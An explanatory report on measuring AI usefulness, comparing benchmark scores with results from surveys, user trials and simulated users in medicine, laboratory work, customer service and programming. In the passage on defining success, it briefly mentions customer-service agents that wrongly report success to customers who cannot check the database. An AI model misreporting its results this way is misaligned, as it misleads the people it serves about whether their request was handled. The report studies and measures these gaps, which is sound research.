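Researchers can use surveys to ask people for the comparison that logs lack. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months, and half regularly used Claude Code.

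The survey distinguished speed from value. The question about speed concerned how much longer people's tasks would take without AI. Three other questions approached value in different ways:

| What the survey asked | An answer that means AI doubled the value |
|---|---|
| How long would equally valuable work have taken without AI? | Two months for last month's work |
| How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you? | Two |
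| What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI? | Half |

The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. To see why speed can be higher, suppose someone spends 36 hours a week on work that AI doesn't affect and four hours using AI to build a website that would take 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, or 3.9 times as long. But if the website hardly matters, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

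Respondents also answered one of the value questions for past and future dates. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR checked the answers for signs of carelessness, such as identical ratings for every activity or value estimates that contradicted each other. It removed ten of the original 359 respondents because they had too many of these signs. It also looked closely at seven people who had given an answer of at least 10 times to two or more value questions:

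| METR's assessment | People |
|---|---|
| Public work showed that the answer was too high | 2 |
| Claims about the agents' abilities seemed doubtful | 2 |
| Agents did a lot of useful work, but the gain was probably in speed or quantity | 1 |
| Not enough information to judge | 2 |

None of the seven cases clearly supported a tenfold gain in value. These checks can expose careless or exaggerated answers, but a person can be consistent and still wrong. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down.

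METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about that trial and so gave more realistic answers. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that benefits less from AI.

Another reason to doubt the results is that the sample doesn't represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. The response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts.

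Surveys are still useful because they cover people and tasks that trials now miss. Developers who refused to join METR's second trial, or withheld tasks from it, can still answer questions about all of their work. Surveys can also cover work that never appears in an agent's log. AI companies can run them internally at little cost. METR recommends surveying managers as well, since they may judge the value of someone's work more objectively than the person who did it.

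Questions with real consequences might also produce more careful answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests asking people how much compensation they would want for losing access, then taking access away from some of them for a month. If researchers randomly chose who lost access among people who had accepted the same price, they could also compare the work of those who lost it with the work of those who kept it.

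## Benchmark scores compared with results from people

A benchmark score is a good guide to an agent's usefulness only if agents that do better alone also do better with people. Researchers have tested this link in medicine, laboratory work, customer service and programming.

### Ten medical scenarios

The most thorough comparison is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which tests models alone, with real people, with simulated people and on exam questions. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

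The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Three doctors had agreed on the right next step for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from that list.

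| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right next step about as often as people with a model, but was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming them correctly were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of roughly 46%. Access to a model therefore produced neither augmentation nor synergy. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

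### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point:

| Model | Alone, with the full scenario | In conversation with a participant | In the participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

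The success rate fell by about 26 percentage points on average when the model worked from a participant's description instead of the full scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Participants' incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants began with only some of the necessary information, and seven of them added more later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes, such as giving too much weight to one unimportant word in a message.

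Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. People without medical training may not know that this detail matters, but a doctor would have asked about it.

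The second loss happened after the model had made a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Experts should be less likely to leave out important details, because they know which ones to report. Failing to accept a correct answer from the AI is more of a concern for them. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, doctors failed to correct more than half of their wrong answers when GPT-5 had offered the right diagnosis.

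Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models might ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly. The participants also acted out a written case, without the pain or worry that might make a real patient more careful or less clear.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios. MedQA is a benchmark made of questions from medical licensing exams. In all 30 combinations of three models and ten scenarios, the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In several, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of its users named a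 relevant condition.

A benchmark that overestimates users' results can still be useful if higher scores go with better results. Here, exam scores and user scores were largely uncorrelated. But some of the exam scores were imprecise, which weakens any correlation. Only six questions covered tinnitus, for example, so one question could change that score by 17 points. A larger set of questions might have predicted users' results somewhat better.

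For the second check, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it a scenario, told it to speak like someone with no medical knowledge and let it consult one of the three models. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right next step 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied far less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or none did.

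Bean and colleagues fitted a line to each model's results to see whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for real people. A slope of 1 would mean that real scores rose as much as simulated scores. For next steps, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so real scores rose by only two or three points for every ten-point rise in simulated scores. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so simulated scores did not predict real ones.

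### Expert-level scores and novices in a laboratory

In a second comparison, Hong and colleagues' trial at Active Site, a research organisation, tested whether AI models that could outscore experts on biology benchmarks would help novices do practical work. AI systems had begun to reach this standard by early 2025. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

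The participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups. People with models did not complete the core sequence of tasks significantly more often than people with only the internet (p = 0.76), but the trial couldn't rule out a gain, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models ran from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it.

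This result surprised most subject experts and experienced forecasters. However, the trial not only involved people but also required manual skill, whereas the benchmarks used written questions. A model's high score could therefore be accurate even if the model was of limited help in a laboratory. The trial may also understate how much the models could help practised users, because 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image.

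Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Simulated customers

Many agent benchmarks use simulated users. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop, and a language model plays the customer. A script then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

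In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on 165 of these tasks and kept the agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people.

Simulated customers were easier to serve because they gave more information at once and complained less. Zhou and colleagues compared each habit with the human rate:

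Similarity = 100 × 2 × min(simulator's rate, people's rate) / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

When simulating a user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a similarity score of 48. Short messages made up 1.0% of its messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. Zhou and colleagues combined many such scores with measures of how closely the simulator matched people's task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best of 31 simulators scored 76 out of 100 overall, compared with 93 when different groups of people were compared with each other.

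Training simulators on real conversations is one possible remedy. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulation methods, cites work by Naous and colleagues in which simulators trained this way made assistants look substantially worse, revealing weaknesses that hadn't shown up with more cooperative simulators. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to act like users or people, and the agent did worse with them than with real customers. The researchers attribute this mainly to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions; one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

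Changing the instructions may not solve the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 71 to 65. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (Virdi and Pu, 2026) reports a similar problem. Six participants gave a model instructions for reproducing a page layout, and their final layouts scored 0.75 out of 1 on average. When Claude gave the instructions, the score was 0.93. People built up the page gradually, while Claude described all of it in the first message. Limiting Claude to four elements per message slowed it down but left the final score about the same.

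Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on the retail tasks from τ-bench with four models playing the customer, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks like a close match, but the average concealed large errors in both directions:

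| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 | 50% | 45.2% |

Chance probably explains some of the difference on the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues counted a task as one of the hardest if the agent failed all five simulated attempts, but the agent might have succeeded on a sixth.

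The definition of success also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the script marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the script passed. The script can reject a good alternative solution, and customers, who can't see the database, may believe an agent that wrongly reports success.

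### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It marks an agent's code change, or patch, as correct if it passes automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and decided whether they would merge them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or an agent.

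They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI patches must reflect differences in taste or standards. METR therefore adjusted the results:

Adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 34 / 68, or 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The agents' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

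Some rejected patches were untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others had passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the problem.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. An analyst or developer working with an agent can also send work back, so the time needed to make a patch acceptable would be a more useful measure than whether reviewers accept the first version. METR suggests a study of this kind. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

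METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrank to 4 points a year, with a large margin of error, when METR included only the models that led the field when they were released.

### Benchmarks scored by human acceptance

Some newer benchmarks try to build a client's or maintainer's standards into the score. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the company's new model, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

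This benchmark is closer to real work than an exam is, but the agent still works alone. If 41% of its projects are acceptable, its value to a client depends on how easily the client can recognise and repair the other 59%.

FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, tests whether code is good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the criteria for marking them. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed them. Such a patch scores zero, however good the rest of it is.

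In one task, the agent had to route every warning in a program through a new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the lines of a single warning would end up in different places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

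Automated tests and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria to each new submission, without a maintainer reading it, so the score is a prediction of the maintainers' verdict. A blind review like METR's would show how often maintainers agree with that prediction.

Scores have risen quickly. When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Fable 5 29.3%. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. Because the benchmark had changed, the rise from 29.3% to 49.1% doesn't measure how much the models improved.

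### Errors that spoil a comparison

Benchmark scores can differ from results with people because the tasks differ, even if people make no difference to the agent's performance. When FrontierCode launched, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Anyone who compared the last figure with developers' success on ordinary work would badly underestimate the model. METR's two reviews of AI code are hard to compare for the same reason. Human solutions to the problems in the earlier, smaller review changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later one. Bean and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by giving the models and the participants the same scenarios.

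Models and dates need to match too. METR's first trial with developers mostly involved Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so comparing its 19% slowdown with Fable 5.2's benchmark scores would mix up the effect of working with people and the effect of more than a year of progress in models. The same model can also perform differently in different software. In *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents answer questions about research projects, GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% in one agent program and 45.5% in another. A benchmark result from the first program would be a poor match for a user study that used the second.

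Unequal scoring is harder to notice. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named one relevant condition and did not penalise wrong guesses, which favours long lists. If each condition has a 39% chance of being right, independently of the others, someone who names five will succeed more than 90% of the time. Participants named 1.33 on average, so a model that gave longer lists would have had an advantage unrelated to medical judgement. Limiting everyone to the same number of answers would remove that advantage.

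An agent's lead over people can also look too small if people in the control group use AI. Suppose analysts get 50% of forecasts right without AI and 70% with a chatbot, and an agent alone gets 65%. If 60% of the supposedly unaided analysts use a chatbot, their group's average rises to 62%. The agent then appears to beat unaided analysts by three percentage points instead of 15. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the control group's laptops and network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

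Ceiling effects occur when a test is so easy that nearly everyone gets close to full marks. Working alone, all three of Bean and colleagues' models named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time, with Llama 3 scoring highest and Command R+ lowest. In conversations with people, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often. That reversal could be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about six points. But scores near 100% also make it hard to tell which model copes better with an incomplete description. The laboratory trial had the opposite problem, because very few people in either group finished.

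Finally, an average can hide a few serious failures. Suppose one forecasting agent makes ten errors in 100 forecasts, each costing the company $1,000. A second agent makes only five errors. Four cost $1,000 each, but the fifth leaves every shop without stock and costs $50,000. The second agent is more accurate, yet its errors cost $54,000 in total, compared with $10,000 for the first. Bean and colleagues give the same score to sending someone with a brain bleed to bed as to choosing a routine appointment when an urgent one was needed.

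An agent's failures can also be concentrated in one group of users or one kind of request. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people. The better of GPT-5.5's two results on *SlackBench* included scores of 60.9% on searching for information and 25.7% on questions that had no valid answer or rested on a false assumption. Even if an agent's overall score looks reasonable, its invented answers could waste a lot of a user's time.

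### What benchmarks do better

Researchers can use benchmarks to compare many agents under the same conditions. Li and colleagues tested 33 combinations of model and software three times on each of 140 questions, almost 14,000 runs in total. The combinations included several models released in autumn 2026. A user study with 55 people for each combination would need more than 1,800 participants. They would differ in skill, and each could do only a few tasks before tiring or learning from experience.

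Benchmarks save money mostly when they are reused, because a good one can cost as much to build as a trial. The author writing for METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in total. Developers can run an existing benchmark on a new model within days, while a new trial needs new participants. But the same author notes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, which makes the annual costs of benchmarks and trials more similar.

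Benchmarks are also more up to date than user studies. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and Bean and colleagues published their results more than a year after collecting their data. By the time a user study is published, the model it describes may no longer be available. Its findings about how people leave out details or ignore good suggestions may still hold, but its success rates probably won't.

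The METR author therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use for every model. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for simulated users. Researchers would compare many agents in simulation, then have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and report whether the agents still rank in the same order. The retail company could run each new version of its forecasting agent on 40 past requests, then have analysts work with the best two or three versions on a sample of those requests.
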